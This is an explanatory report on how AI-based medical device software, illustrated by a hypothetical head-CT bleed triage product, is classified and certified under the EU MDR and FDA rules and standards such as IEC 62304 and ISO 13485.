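# Medical device software standards and the certification of AI-based clinical products

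## What is certified, by whom, and where standards come in

Medical device software is software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as detecting a disease, monitoring a patient or working out a dose. In the European Union and the United States, a company may sell it only if it meets the legal requirements for medical devices, much as with an infusion pump. For most software that diagnoses, triages or guides treatment, an outside body must also agree before the first sale. In the EU this is usually a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU country has designated to assess devices and issue certificates. In the US it is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency. International standards such as ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 describe how to run such a company, build its software and control the risks. These standards are not law, and meeting them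 does not by itself give a company permission to sell.

### An example: software that moves urgent head scans forward

A hypothetical product checks head CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) as they arrive on a hospital's radiology worklist. It marks those on which it suspects bleeding inside the skull and moves them up the list, since a patient with a bleed may be twentieth in line. Its intended purpose is to flag suspected bleeding on head CT scans of adults so that radiologists can read those scans sooner. Its users are hospital radiologists, who still read every scan and make the diagnosis.

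The product has four parts. The image import takes in scans from the hospital's systems and checks that the product can handle them. The trained model, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to past scans and not from rules a programmer wrote, sorts each scan into "suspected bleed" or "no suspected bleed". The list reordering moves the suspected bleeds up the radiologist's list, and the display marks them on the screen. Only the model involves machine learning, but a fault in any of the other three parts can do as much damage. For example, if the import drops the last slices of a scan, even a very accurate model will miss a bleed there.

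Similar products already exist. An FDA document for Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma describes an algorithm that passes its findings to an imaging system for worklist prioritisation. The consultancy Innolitics republishes FDA summaries of other products, which are also cautiously designed. InferRead CT Stroke.AI does not alter images or remove cases from the queue. Radiologists notified by Rapid ICH remain responsible for viewing the full images. A third product never lowers a scan's existing priority. The invented product has all of these limits too, though moving one scan up the queue still delays the others. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. These figures come from a single deployment and do not measure patient outcomes.

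### When software counts as a medical device

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), is the binding text in Europe. Its definition of a medical device includes software that the manufacturer intends for purposes such as the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. It does not cover lifestyle and well-being apps, or general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it.

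Whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, and the manufacturer cannot settle that with a disclaimer. Under the MDR, the intended purpose follows from the label, the instructions for use, the clinical evaluation, and the promotional and sales material. If the instructions call the bleed software a "workflow tool" but the brochure promises that it catches haemorrhages, the brochure's claim counts. The same trained model could therefore have a medical purpose when sold to an emergency department but not when sold to a university for sorting an archive of old scans for teaching.

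The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together representatives of the member states, has worked through the harder cases. The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which the group revised in June 2025, keeps invoicing, staff planning and simple record search out of the definition. Software that searches medical images for findings in support of a diagnosis can fall within it. One point surprises people: the risk of harm plays no part in this decision. A staff-planning system that crashes may leave a ward without nurses, and it is still not a medical device. (The guidance does not bind anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding reading of the law.)

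Software with a medical purpose of its own is medical device software whether or not it also drives hardware. The MDCG gives the example of a program that analyses images for melanoma and directs a laser scanner. Software that only operates a machine, and contributes no medical information of its own, can still come under the MDR as an accessory to that machine. It does not matter where the code runs, so the bleed software would be a device on a hospital server, in the cloud, or built into the CT scanner.

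Under US law, whether software is a medical device also depends on its "intended use". In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device, but kept software that analyses medical images.

### What the law demands and what the standards add

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must run a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, making, checking and correcting its products), manage risks, evaluate the device clinically and keep technical documentation that a reviewer can use to judge the product. Hospitals that build devices for their own patients are exempt from most of these requirements, but only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent device on the market meets the patients' needs.

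These duties are broad and do not specify how a programmer should test a module or when to repeat the test. This is deliberate. EU product law sets only essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to guidance on the European Commission's site. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop these standards at the Commission's request, often by adopting an international text. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. The reviewer takes the matching legal requirement as met and then considers whether the company actually followed the standard.

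A company may choose not to follow harmonised standards. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Harmonised standards for medical devices*, the manufacturer must then document in some other way that it meets the legal requirements. This is usually more work, because the company has to defend its own method as well as its product. Manufacturers have less freedom with common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing or insufficient. They must follow these specifications or justify a solution that is at least as safe.

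The current version of IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, dates from 2015. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, noted that this version is not harmonised under the MDR but represents the state of the art. Complying with it therefore confers no legal presumption of conformity, but a company that ignores it will still have to justify that choice. Work on a new edition has been slow. The committee had to address nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and the Johner Institute thinks publication may slip to 2029.

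In the US the counterpart is the recognised consensus standard. The FDA recognises standards in whole, in part or not at all, and publishes its decisions in a database. Following a recognised standard is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates it by reference (FDA, *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*). For example, ISO 13485 became mandatory in February 2026, when the FDA's quality rules incorporated it. A company that conforms to a recognised standard can submit a declaration of conformity and may then need to submit less test documentation. It cannot declare conformity to a standard that the FDA has declined to recognise, although it may still cite the standard as background for its methods. For software, the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages manufacturers to consider IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 but does not require either.

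Six standards matter most for a product like the bleed software. In their names, ISO stands for the International Organization for Standardization and IEC for the International Electrotechnical Commission.

- ISO 13485 covers the company's quality management system.
- ISO 14971 covers risk management: finding out how a device could hurt someone, reducing that risk and judging what remains.
- IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning through testing to maintenance.
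- IEC 62366-1 covers usability, and in particular the mistakes that users make because of the design.
- IEC 82304-1 covers health software sold as a product in its own right, without dedicated hardware.
- IEC 81001-5-1 covers cybersecurity work during development and maintenance.

### Why the standards reach into the development process

Most of that list concerns how people work, not what the finished product must achieve. The usual reason given is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals had installed only eleven of them, but between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these events from lawsuits and government files.

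An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that monitored the beam. AECL did not duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One person had written that software over several years and apparently left very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

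In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. She was experienced and made the correction so quickly that the program missed part of it, leaving some of the machine's settings in one mode and some in the other. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The machine often paused for no good reason, so she pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads; Leveson and Turner report later simulations that put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same sequence gave a second patient there a fatal overdose. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, had been unable to reproduce the fault after the first accident, but the hospital's physicist and the operator did so after the second,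 once they realised that it depended on typing speed.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug. There it blew fuses, because the hardware circuits kept the beam off.

This is a good argument for controlling how people make software. AECL's quality manager cited 2,700 hours of testing, which he later explained meant hours of use, but ordinary use was unlikely to expose a fault triggered by fast typing, however long it went on. Written specifications, a hazard analysis that properly covered the software and a second safeguard would have had a better chance of catching it. ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 now call for measures of this kind.

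The Therac-25 accidents are a weaker argument for trusting the standards. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, while nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the code was properly implemented. If a company that makes software for detecting brain bleeds never asks how its model should treat scans of patients with metal clips in the skull, the product will reach hospitals with that omission even if its code is flawless. Leveson and Turner had also warned that standards can limit the safety efforts of companies that feel they have done their duty once they comply.

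### Who decides, and what "certified" means

A certificate or a clearance is a decision about a particular company or a particular product. Europe and the US organise that decision differently.

In the EU, manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices assess their own products. Diagnostic software nearly always falls into a higher risk class, so its maker needs a notified body. The notified body audits and certifies the company's quality management system. It also reviews a sample of technical files for devices in the middle risk classes and every file for the riskiest devices, which receive a product certificate as well. Certification allows the manufacturer to sign a declaration that the device conforms to the MDR and put the CE marking on it. On 16 December 2025, the Commission published a proposal that, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, would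 relax some classification rules and drop the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. The European Parliament is due to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

In the US, a company sends the FDA a submission about one product, and the agency, rather than a notified body, decides. The submission takes one of three main forms: a 510(k), for a product the company argues is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market; a De Novo request, for a new type of device with moderate risk; or a premarket approval (PMA) application, for a high-risk device. The FDA can inspect the company's quality system but issues no certificate for it. A European quality-system certificate is therefore not enough to sell a device in the US, nor is an FDA clearance enough to sell one in Europe.

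Software suppliers sometimes use the phrase "IEC 62304 certified", which means much less than it seems to. A test laboratory may examine a company's development records and attest that they fit the standard, but this is only an opinion on how the company builds software. It does not authorise any product in Europe or the US, or show whether the bleed software finds bleeds. The Johner Institute points out that even a declaration of conformity to an FDA-recognised standard is not necessarily enough for approval.

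Innolitics (2026) published a summary for Harrison-AI's brain CT triage product that lists compliance with ISO 13485, ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and IEC 62366-1, and separately reports a performance test on 2,027 scans from five US hospital networks. An accurate claim for such a product names the regulatory decision and the product together, such as "FDA-cleared for the triage of brain CT scans" or "CE-marked under the MDR". It is fair to add "Developed in conformity with IEC 62304" to describe how the product was developed.

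## Deciding the risk class and the review route

Once software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has to work out its risk class. The class determines who reviews the product, how closely, and how much evidence the company has to collect, so most later costs depend on it. The EU has four classes, from I for the lowest risk through IIa and IIb to III for the highest. The US has three, numbered I to III. The numerals look alike, but a product can sit near the top of the European scale and in the middle of the American one. (The A, B and C software safety classes in IEC 62304 are another scale altogether, for development work.)

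### Rule 11 of the MDR

Rule 11 of the classification rules in Annex VIII of the MDR covers software. Under its broadest part, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. According to the MDCG, this part covers medical device software in general, including programs that estimate the risk of a future disease.

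A narrower part of Rule 11 puts software that only monitors bodily processes in class IIa too, or in IIb if it follows vital signs such as breathing or heart rate and a change could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I, but very little software falls into this group. The MDCG's examples are an app that tracks fertility to help users conceive and an app that turns symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder. The 2025 revision of the guidance added examples and clarifications but did not change the structure of Rule 11, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's summary.

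"May cause" is a low bar, since almost any wrong diagnosis could lead to a death through some chain of events. To make the rule workable, the MDCG borrows a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) that combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with how much the software's information influences the decision.

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
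|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The MDCG offers this table only as an illustration, but the MDCG's own examples follow it. Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is class IIb because it diagnoses a serious condition. Software that ranks chemotherapy options is only class IIa, even though cancer is a critical condition, because it informs a doctor who then chooses the treatment.

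Other rules can raise the class. Software that drives a piece of hardware cannot be in a lower class than the hardware, and when several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. The melanoma program that directs a laser scanner is in class III because it diagnoses cancer, although the scanner is in class IIa. A depression therapy program that adjusts treatment based on its own diagnosis is also in class III, under a separate rule for closed-loop systems. If a specialist chooses the therapy after looking at the program's output, the program is in class IIa.

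Certifying a device in class III costs much more than in class IIb. With some exceptions, a class III device needs a clinical investigation (a study of the device in patients) as well as the notified body's review of its technical file.

### The bleed software in Europe

Bleeding inside the skull is a critical situation, so the class depends on what the software does. Many of these bleeds are strokes, which makes one of the MDCG's examples closely relevant. In that example, software that analyses images to diagnose acute stroke, so that doctors can decide on treatment, is class III.

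However, the bleed software changes the order in which radiologists read scans and leaves the diagnosis to them. The IMDRF counts triage as driving clinical management. Its definition appears in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies. The MDCG's table puts software that drives clinical management in a critical situation in class IIb.

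A strict reviewer could still argue for class III. Rule 11 does not distinguish between software that diagnoses and software that drives clinical management, and if the model misses a bleed, the scan stays twentieth in line and the patient may die waiting. The reviewer must follow the rule's wording, "may cause death", but not the table. IIb is the better reading, because otherwise the table's middle column would never apply to critical cases. But a company that plans for IIb should write down its reasoning and settle the question with its notified body before it designs its clinical evidence.

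EUDAMED, the EU's device database, offers limited evidence of how software is classified in practice. In April 2026, COCIR found only three class III software entries there, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators and none for diagnosis. However, Borrás noted in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* that several EUDAMED modules would become mandatory only in May 2026, so the database may have been missing many products.

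### The three US routes

In the US, all device classes are subject to general controls, the basic duties of any device company. Class II adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III requires premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding review route.

New devices start at the top. Under a 1976 law, any device that was not on the market before 28 May of that year falls automatically into class III, however harmless it is, until the FDA decides otherwise. There are two common ways down:

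- **510(k).** The older device to which the company compares its product, called the predicate, must not itself need a PMA. The new product then joins the predicate's class.
- **De Novo.** If there is no suitable predicate, the company asks the FDA to create a new device type in class I or II. Companies once had to file a 510(k) and fail before they could ask. They can now apply directly.

A successful De Novo request also helps competitors, who can use the new device as their predicate. Triage software got its device type this way. In September 2017, Viz.ai requested De Novo classification of ContaCT, which looks for signs of stroke on CT scans and alerts a specialist. The FDA granted the request in February 2018 and later added the device type to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020)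 defines the type and sets out its controls. In April 2020, the agency cleared CuraRad-ICH, a close counterpart of the invented product, as a class II device of this type, as a letter republished by Innolitics shows.

The bleed software fits the definition if it helps to prioritise images and notify chosen clinicians without removing cases from the reading queue or marking or highlighting a specific location in the original image. It must also run alongside the usual standard of care, which remains the default for every patient.

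A design team could easily break that last limit by accident. The bleed software marks scans on a list, which is allowed. If a developer adds a red outline around the suspected bleed, which radiologists might well like, the product no longer fits 892.2080. The entry for this device type in the FDA's *Product Classification* database rules out any information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. With the outline, the product would need a predicate from another device type, such as software for detection and diagnosis, and would have to pass different tests.

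The special controls determine most of what the company must do. It must describe its algorithm in detail, fix its test protocols in advance and show that the triage is effective, for example by a shorter time until radiologists review urgent scans. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups to give a usable estimate of performance for each. The labelling must name the patient population, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail.

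Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency refused on 1 April 2026. The FDA argued that having one product cleared does not show that a company will develop the next one properly. As evidence, it cited one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every submission of this type that it eventually cleared, each time partly because of weak test methods or results, and many of these companies already had an earlier product on the market. The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice a change that made a device unsafe. The FDA replied that, for an individual patient, nobody may know the true answer until after the software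 has misled someone.

### Why one product gets two classes

The bleed software is therefore class IIb in Europe, with an argument for class III, and class II in the US. The difference comes from the classification rules rather than from disagreement about the danger. The FDA lists delayed care as a risk, both for a patient whose scan the software fails to prioritise and for other patients pushed back by a false alarm. Europe's Rule 11 sets the class by the severity of the possible harm, whereas US law lets the FDA put a device in class II, even if its failure could kill, once the agency is satisfied that known controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

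This is why stroke software can be in the top risk class in the EU and the middle class in the US. The two examples are not fully comparable, since the MDCG's stroke software makes a diagnosis and ContaCT only raises an alert. A US company that wanted to sell software to diagnose stroke without a radiologist could not rely on the triage rule.

### Decision support that escapes US review

Some software for clinicians needs no FDA review at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old, explains the exemption that Congress created in 2016. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions:

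1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

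The bleed software fails the first condition because it analyses CT images. It would still fail if it showed the radiologist how the model reached its result, since the software has to meet all four conditions. A program that compares a patient's written record with a guideline on blood thinners and shows how it reached its result could meet all four.

The January guidance also loosens the treatment of software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

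Europe has no matching exemption. The MDCG considers software a medical device when it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, even if the doctor can check every step. The chemotherapy program in class IIa might need no review in the US, provided it worked from written findings and not from the images.

### One sentence in the intended purpose

The risk class depends on the intended purpose, so changing one verb in its wording can change the class. Here are three versions of that wording for software that looks for blood on head CT scans.

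| Intended purpose | EU class today | US position |
|---|---|---|
| "Diagnoses bleeding to guide emergency treatment" | III | Outside the triage rule; needs another predicate, a De Novo request or a PMA |
| "Prioritises scans with suspected bleeding for earlier reading" | IIb, possibly III | Class II, by 510(k) |
| "Informs radiologists of possible old bleeds, for routine follow-up" | IIa | Still a device, because it analyses images; outside the triage rule, because nothing is urgent |

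Writing "informs" without changing the product should not lower its risk class. Under the IMDRF's definition, information that merely informs will not trigger an immediate or near-term action, but moving a scan up the queue is meant to trigger one. The third version in the table describes a different product, which people would use differently and with less at stake.

Sales material forms part of the intended purpose, so it can undo careful wording in the instructions. Suppose the instructions for the bleed software use the word "prioritises", but the company tells hospital managers in a slide that emergency doctors can start treatment before the radiologist has looked. In Europe, that slide describes software for treatment decisions in a critical situation, which is class III. The company has a certificate for a lower class and no clinical evidence for the claim. Under the MDCG's guidance,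 software without clinical evidence for its medical claims may not carry the CE marking as a medical device or be marketed with those claims. In the US, the same slide encourages clinicians to treat an alert as a diagnosis, which the FDA lists as a risk of triage software.

Experienced manufacturers write a product's limits into its official description. For example, the summary for Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a chest X-ray product, republished by Innolitics, excludes using the product to direct attention to parts of an image and using its results alone for clinical decisions. The marketing department needs to know these limits as well as the engineers do.

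### The proposed new Rule 11

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would rewrite Rule 11. It is still going through the Parliament and the Council, so the current rule applies for now. Under the new text, software for diagnosis, treatment and similar purposes would be "classified as class I" by default, with these exceptions:

- class III: a critical situation "with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration" of health;
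- class IIb: a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or software that drives clinical management in a critical situation;
- class IIa: a non-serious situation, or software that drives management in a serious situation or informs it in a critical or serious one.

Lawyers disagree about how the proposed EU revision would change software classification. In *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), Osborne Clarke expects lower-risk software to move to a lower class, relying partly on the Commission's explanatory memorandum. In *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, Gleiss Lutz describes class I as the new general rule and a fundamental change, but warns that the exceptions could leave hardly any software in that class. Borrás expects almost all medical device software to stay in class IIa or above.

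The wording favours Borrás. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions cover all of these. Software for a mild allergy would be class IIa because a mild allergy is a non-serious situation. The Commission may well have meant to open up class I, but a notified body would have to apply the rule, not the memorandum.

This dispute makes no difference for the bleed software. Even on the generous reading, class I is for software with little at stake. The product drives clinical management in a critical situation, which puts it in class IIb, as it is today. Class III also remains possible, because the text does not make clear whether the "risk of causing death" has to come from the software's output or from the patient's condition. If the condition is enough, a brain bleed always meets the test, and the product would go to class III because the strictest applicable clause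 determines the class.

COCIR objects to this vagueness too, and to much else. In its view the line between "inform" and "drive" is too unstable to decide anything important, particularly since manufacturers choose their own wording. The Commission has also taken these terms from an IMDRF document of 2014, although a 2025 document from the same forum puts more weight on human control of the software. COCIR would replace them with a single test, whether a health professional oversees the output:

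| | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR also offers a simpler version without class III, in which unsupervised software for critical or serious situations is IIb. It argues that the clinical investigation required for class III is often poorly suited to diagnostic software, because tests on stored cases may give stronger evidence. This is a fair point for software like the bleed detector, which a company can run on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. COCIR's members would also save money in a lower class, and its table would move much of the software for critical conditions down to IIa.

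The oversight test is hard to apply to the bleed software. COCIR defines oversight as the ability to review and correct the output in a timely and clinically meaningful way. A radiologist reads every scan, and if that counts as oversight, the product drops to class IIa. But when the model wrongly labels a scan "no suspected bleed", no one reviews that output until the scan reaches the front of the queue, perhaps hours later. If that is too late to count as oversight, COCIR's main proposal puts the product in class III, two classes above IIa.

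## Setting up the quality management system under ISO 13485

Whether the bleed software ends up in class IIa, IIb or III, a notified body must audit its maker's quality management system before the product can go on sale in Europe. Makers usually base that system on ISO 13485. ISO (2016) published the current edition, and the European Commission has since listed the European version under the MDR, so a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the MDR requirements it covers, but only those. The maker must add procedures for clinical evaluation and a written strategy for regulatory compliance, which the MDR also requires.

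In its practical guide to ISO 13485, ISO (2017) warns that a quality system will not necessarily improve a product. The standard does not set a limit on how many bleeds a detection model may miss, for example. The company has to choose that limit, write it down before the test and keep the result, whatever it is.

### Scope, documents and people

A small software company starts by writing down what its quality management system covers. It may exclude requirements that do not fit its products, such as those on sterile packaging or implants, if it records why. It may exclude design and development only where the law allows, and the MDR does not allow this for a company that develops the software it sells. Teams tend to exclude too much, for example by dropping the installation requirements because they "only ship software" when their engineers connect the image import to each hospital's systems.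 The certificate also states the scope, so a certificate for "image archiving software" does not cover a triage product.

Under document control, someone with authority must approve each procedure before anyone uses it, staff must have the current version, and nobody should be able to use an old one by mistake. Records, such as test results and meeting minutes, are evidence of what happened, so any later change to them has to stay visible. Programmers' existing version-control systems can do most of this, provided they show who approved what.

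For a machine-learning team, the instructions for labelling scans are also a controlled document, although many teams keep them in a shared file that anyone can edit. If someone decides halfway through labelling that small, old bleeds should count as positive, labels made before and after the change will mean different things. The company cannot separate them unless it knows which version of the instructions each labeller followed.

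The company must also define the competence that each job needs, train people where they fall short, check that the training worked and keep records of all this. An engineer with a doctorate in machine learning may still need training in the company's procedure for changing a requirement. Records for the radiologists whose readings serve as the correct answers should show their qualifications and experience with head CT.

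### Design and development control

Clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 divides design and development into steps, each of which leaves a record. In the US, similar rules go back to a 1990 law. Congress had found that faulty design caused a significant proportion of device recalls, according to the FDA's inspection manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026).

| Step | Example for the bleed software | Record an auditor asks for |
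|---|---|---|
| Plan | Who does what, when reviews take place, who approves | The dated plan and its updates |
| Inputs | "Flags a scan within three minutes of arrival"; usability needs; measures from the risk analysis | The approved list of requirements |
| Outputs | The code, the trained model, the instructions for use | A link from each output to its input |
| Review | Engineers and a radiologist decide whether the work can go on | Minutes with names, dates and open actions |
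| Verification | A timing test on the specified server | The test plan and the results |
| Validation | Radiologists use the finished version as intended | The same, plus the reason for testing that version |
| Transfer | Hospitals receive exactly the version that passed | The release checklist, with the model's version number |
| Changes | A new threshold for flagging a scan | The assessment and the approval, both dated before release |

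The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 added requirements on usability, test planning, design transfer and design records, according to the *ISO 13485 Expert Commentary* from BSI, the British standards body. *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, states that verification and validation plans must include the method, sample size and acceptance criteria.

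Under clause 7.3, a team has to decide before testing how many scans it needs, why that number is enough and which score would fail the acceptance criteria. Many machine-learning teams often run a model on every scan they have and report the score instead. A test does not verify the model if an engineer sees a sensitivity of 91% and then sets the requirement at 90%.

Design transfer matters for software even though there is no factory and every copy is identical, because a team that has trained two hundred versions of a model can easily put the wrong one in the installer. The release checklist is meant to catch this mistake.

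Teams usually train their first models long before they have a plan, and ISO 13485 does not forbid this. A company can treat the early work as research and start design control on a stated date. From then on it must keep design control records, and it must show where any older data it still uses came from and who labelled it.

### Suppliers

When a company outsources work that affects the product, it remains responsible for the result. According to RAPS, the controls must be proportionate to the risk and should include written quality agreements. Its *Setting up a Quality Management System* adds that companies must approve and monitor suppliers and keep records of both. The *ISO 13485:2016 Implementation Guide* from NQA, a certification body, goes further, making companies responsible for ensuring that subcontractors also conform to ISO 13485. Taken literally, that would exclude most labelling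 firms and general cloud services. The standard itself requires the company to choose suppliers by stated criteria and check what they deliver, but it does not require suppliers to hold a certificate.

A data-labelling firm may be one of a company's cheapest suppliers and also its riskiest. If the firm's staff mark old bleeds as normal, the model learns to ignore them, and if the same firm labelled the test set, the test will not reveal the problem. The agreement should specify who may label, which version of the instructions they follow, and how the firm settles disagreements, and it should require notice before the firm changes its staff or tools. An auditor will ask for the agreement, the company's evaluation of the firm before signing, and the company's own checks on a sample of the labels.

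If a cloud provider only rents out computers for training, an outage delays the team by a few days, but if it hosts the finished product, the same outage stops alerts from reaching radiologists. No large provider will let a company of ten people audit its data centres, so the company can rely on the provider's standard terms and independent security certificates, test its own backups, and write down why it considers this sufficient. Security certificates do not cover medical device quality, so the company should not treat them as evidence that the product still works after the provider changes something.

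A vendor that supplies a pretrained model under contract can describe the model's training data, say whether the data overlap with the company's test set, and promise notice of changes. An openly published model comes with no such promises, so the company can only fix the exact version, keep a copy, record what the publishers disclosed and test the finished product thoroughly. If a model runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor may update it at any time, its use in a medical device is very hard to justify, because the company does not control which version analyzes the scans.

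### The company's own tools

Clause 4.1.6 requires a company to validate software used in its quality system before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. This is separate from validating the product itself. ISO's technical report *Medical device software* (2017) gives guidance for any software used in design, testing, manufacturing or complaint handling. The effort required depends on the software's complexity, the risk of harm and the track record of the vendor's product.

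For the bleed software, the tools include the program radiologists use to label scans and the experiment tracker, which records the data, code and settings used to train each model. A labelling program that sometimes fails to save a label corrupts the training data without anyone noticing. If the tracker records the wrong dataset, the company cannot show what data it used to train the released model. The tracker's validation record may need only a few pages, covering what the team uses it for, what could go wrong, a short test with known inputs, the result, and the version tested. For online tools that update themselves, the company needs to decide which updates require a new test.

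A machine-learning library that trains the model on the company's computers is a tool, so clause 4.1.6 applies. If the same library also runs inside the product at a hospital, it is a component there, and IEC 62304 applies. AI coding assistants are also tools, but their output varies from one run to the next, so it makes more sense to review and test the code they write than to try to validate the assistants.

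### Complaints and corrective action

Under ISO 13485, a complaint is any written or spoken communication that alleges a deficiency in a released device. If a radiologist casually mentions to a support engineer that the software missed a bleed, the engineer has to record it as a complaint. The company then decides whether to investigate, and must write down its reasons if it does not. It also decides whether it has to inform the authorities.

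Corrective action means removing the cause of a problem so that it does not happen again. For example, the software might miss four bleeds at one hospital in a month because the import drops slices from a new scanner. Running those scans again corrects the four cases. The corrective action is to make the import reject incomplete scans with a visible warning, check that the change causes no new harm, and check again some months later that it worked. BSI notes that the 2016 edition requires corrective action "without undue delay". Preventive action removes the causes of problems before they happen, such as dropped slices from the next scanner model.

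Trained models make this harder. A model with a sensitivity of 95% misses one bleed in twenty even when it works as specified, and opening a corrective action for every miss would take up most of a company's time. The company still has to record each miss and look for patterns by hospital, scanner and type of bleed, because a fault like the import problem first appears as a few misses that look ordinary.

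### The certification audit

A certification body audits the company and issues the ISO 13485 certificate. If the certification body is also a notified body, as is often the case, it can usually combine this audit with the one the MDR requires, though the two certificates remain separate.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents and judge whether the company is ready, including whether it has planned and carried out internal audits and management reviews (meetings where company leaders assess the quality system). In stage 2, they use sampling to check whether people work as the documents describe. An auditor might pick the three-minute requirement, ask for the test that verified it, ask who ran the test, look up that person's training record, and ask how the company validated the program that measured the time. Auditors can come across the same missing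 record in several of these chains.

Auditors grade each nonconformity as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the system works, for example if the company has no process for evaluating suppliers, or has one that nobody follows. The company must correct it, and the auditors must verify the correction, before the company can get a certificate. A minor nonconformity is an isolated lapse, such as one missing training record. The company submits a plan to correct it, and the auditors check the outcome at their next visit. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can together count as a major one.

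Surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and a full recertification audit comes after three years. Under the MDR, the notified body also carries out unannounced audits at least once every five years.

A company can buy template procedures, but it has to generate the records itself by running the quality management system for a while before the Stage 2 audit. That audit requires records of a design review, a supplier evaluation and an internal audit with findings. Writing minutes for a meeting that never happened is falsification, and auditors who discover it will stop trusting the rest of the file. If the team labelled its test scans before it had any procedures, it is usually better to admit the gap and label them again.

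### The American quality rule since February 2026

Until 2 February 2026, a company selling medical devices in Europe and the US had to satisfy both ISO 13485 and a separate FDA rule that had been in force since 1997. The Quality Management System Regulation then replaced the FDA rule and gave ISO 13485:2016 the force of law in the US. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that US law prevails where the standard conflicts with it.

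Most of the FDA's additions tie general clauses of the standard to particular US rules. For example, ISO 13485 requires a company to report complaints to regulators, and the FDA specifies which complaints must go to the agency. Records of complaints, servicing and batches must include the product's unique device identifier (a standard code for the exact product), and the company must check the labelling for accuracy before release. For the bleed software, that means checking the "About" screen as well as the instructions.

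Inspections changed more than the requirements did. *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual for the QMSR age*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the old method as static flowcharts and decision trees, with risk management mostly confined to design. Inspectors now start from what could harm patients, using complaints, recall reports and the company's own risk documents. They then choose requirements from six areas: change control, design and development, management oversight, measurement and improvement, purchasing, and production. Most types of inspection must cover something in each area. A recent 510(k) clearance is one of the signs the FDA uses to choose manufacturers for early inspection, so the maker of the bleed software should expect an inspection soon.

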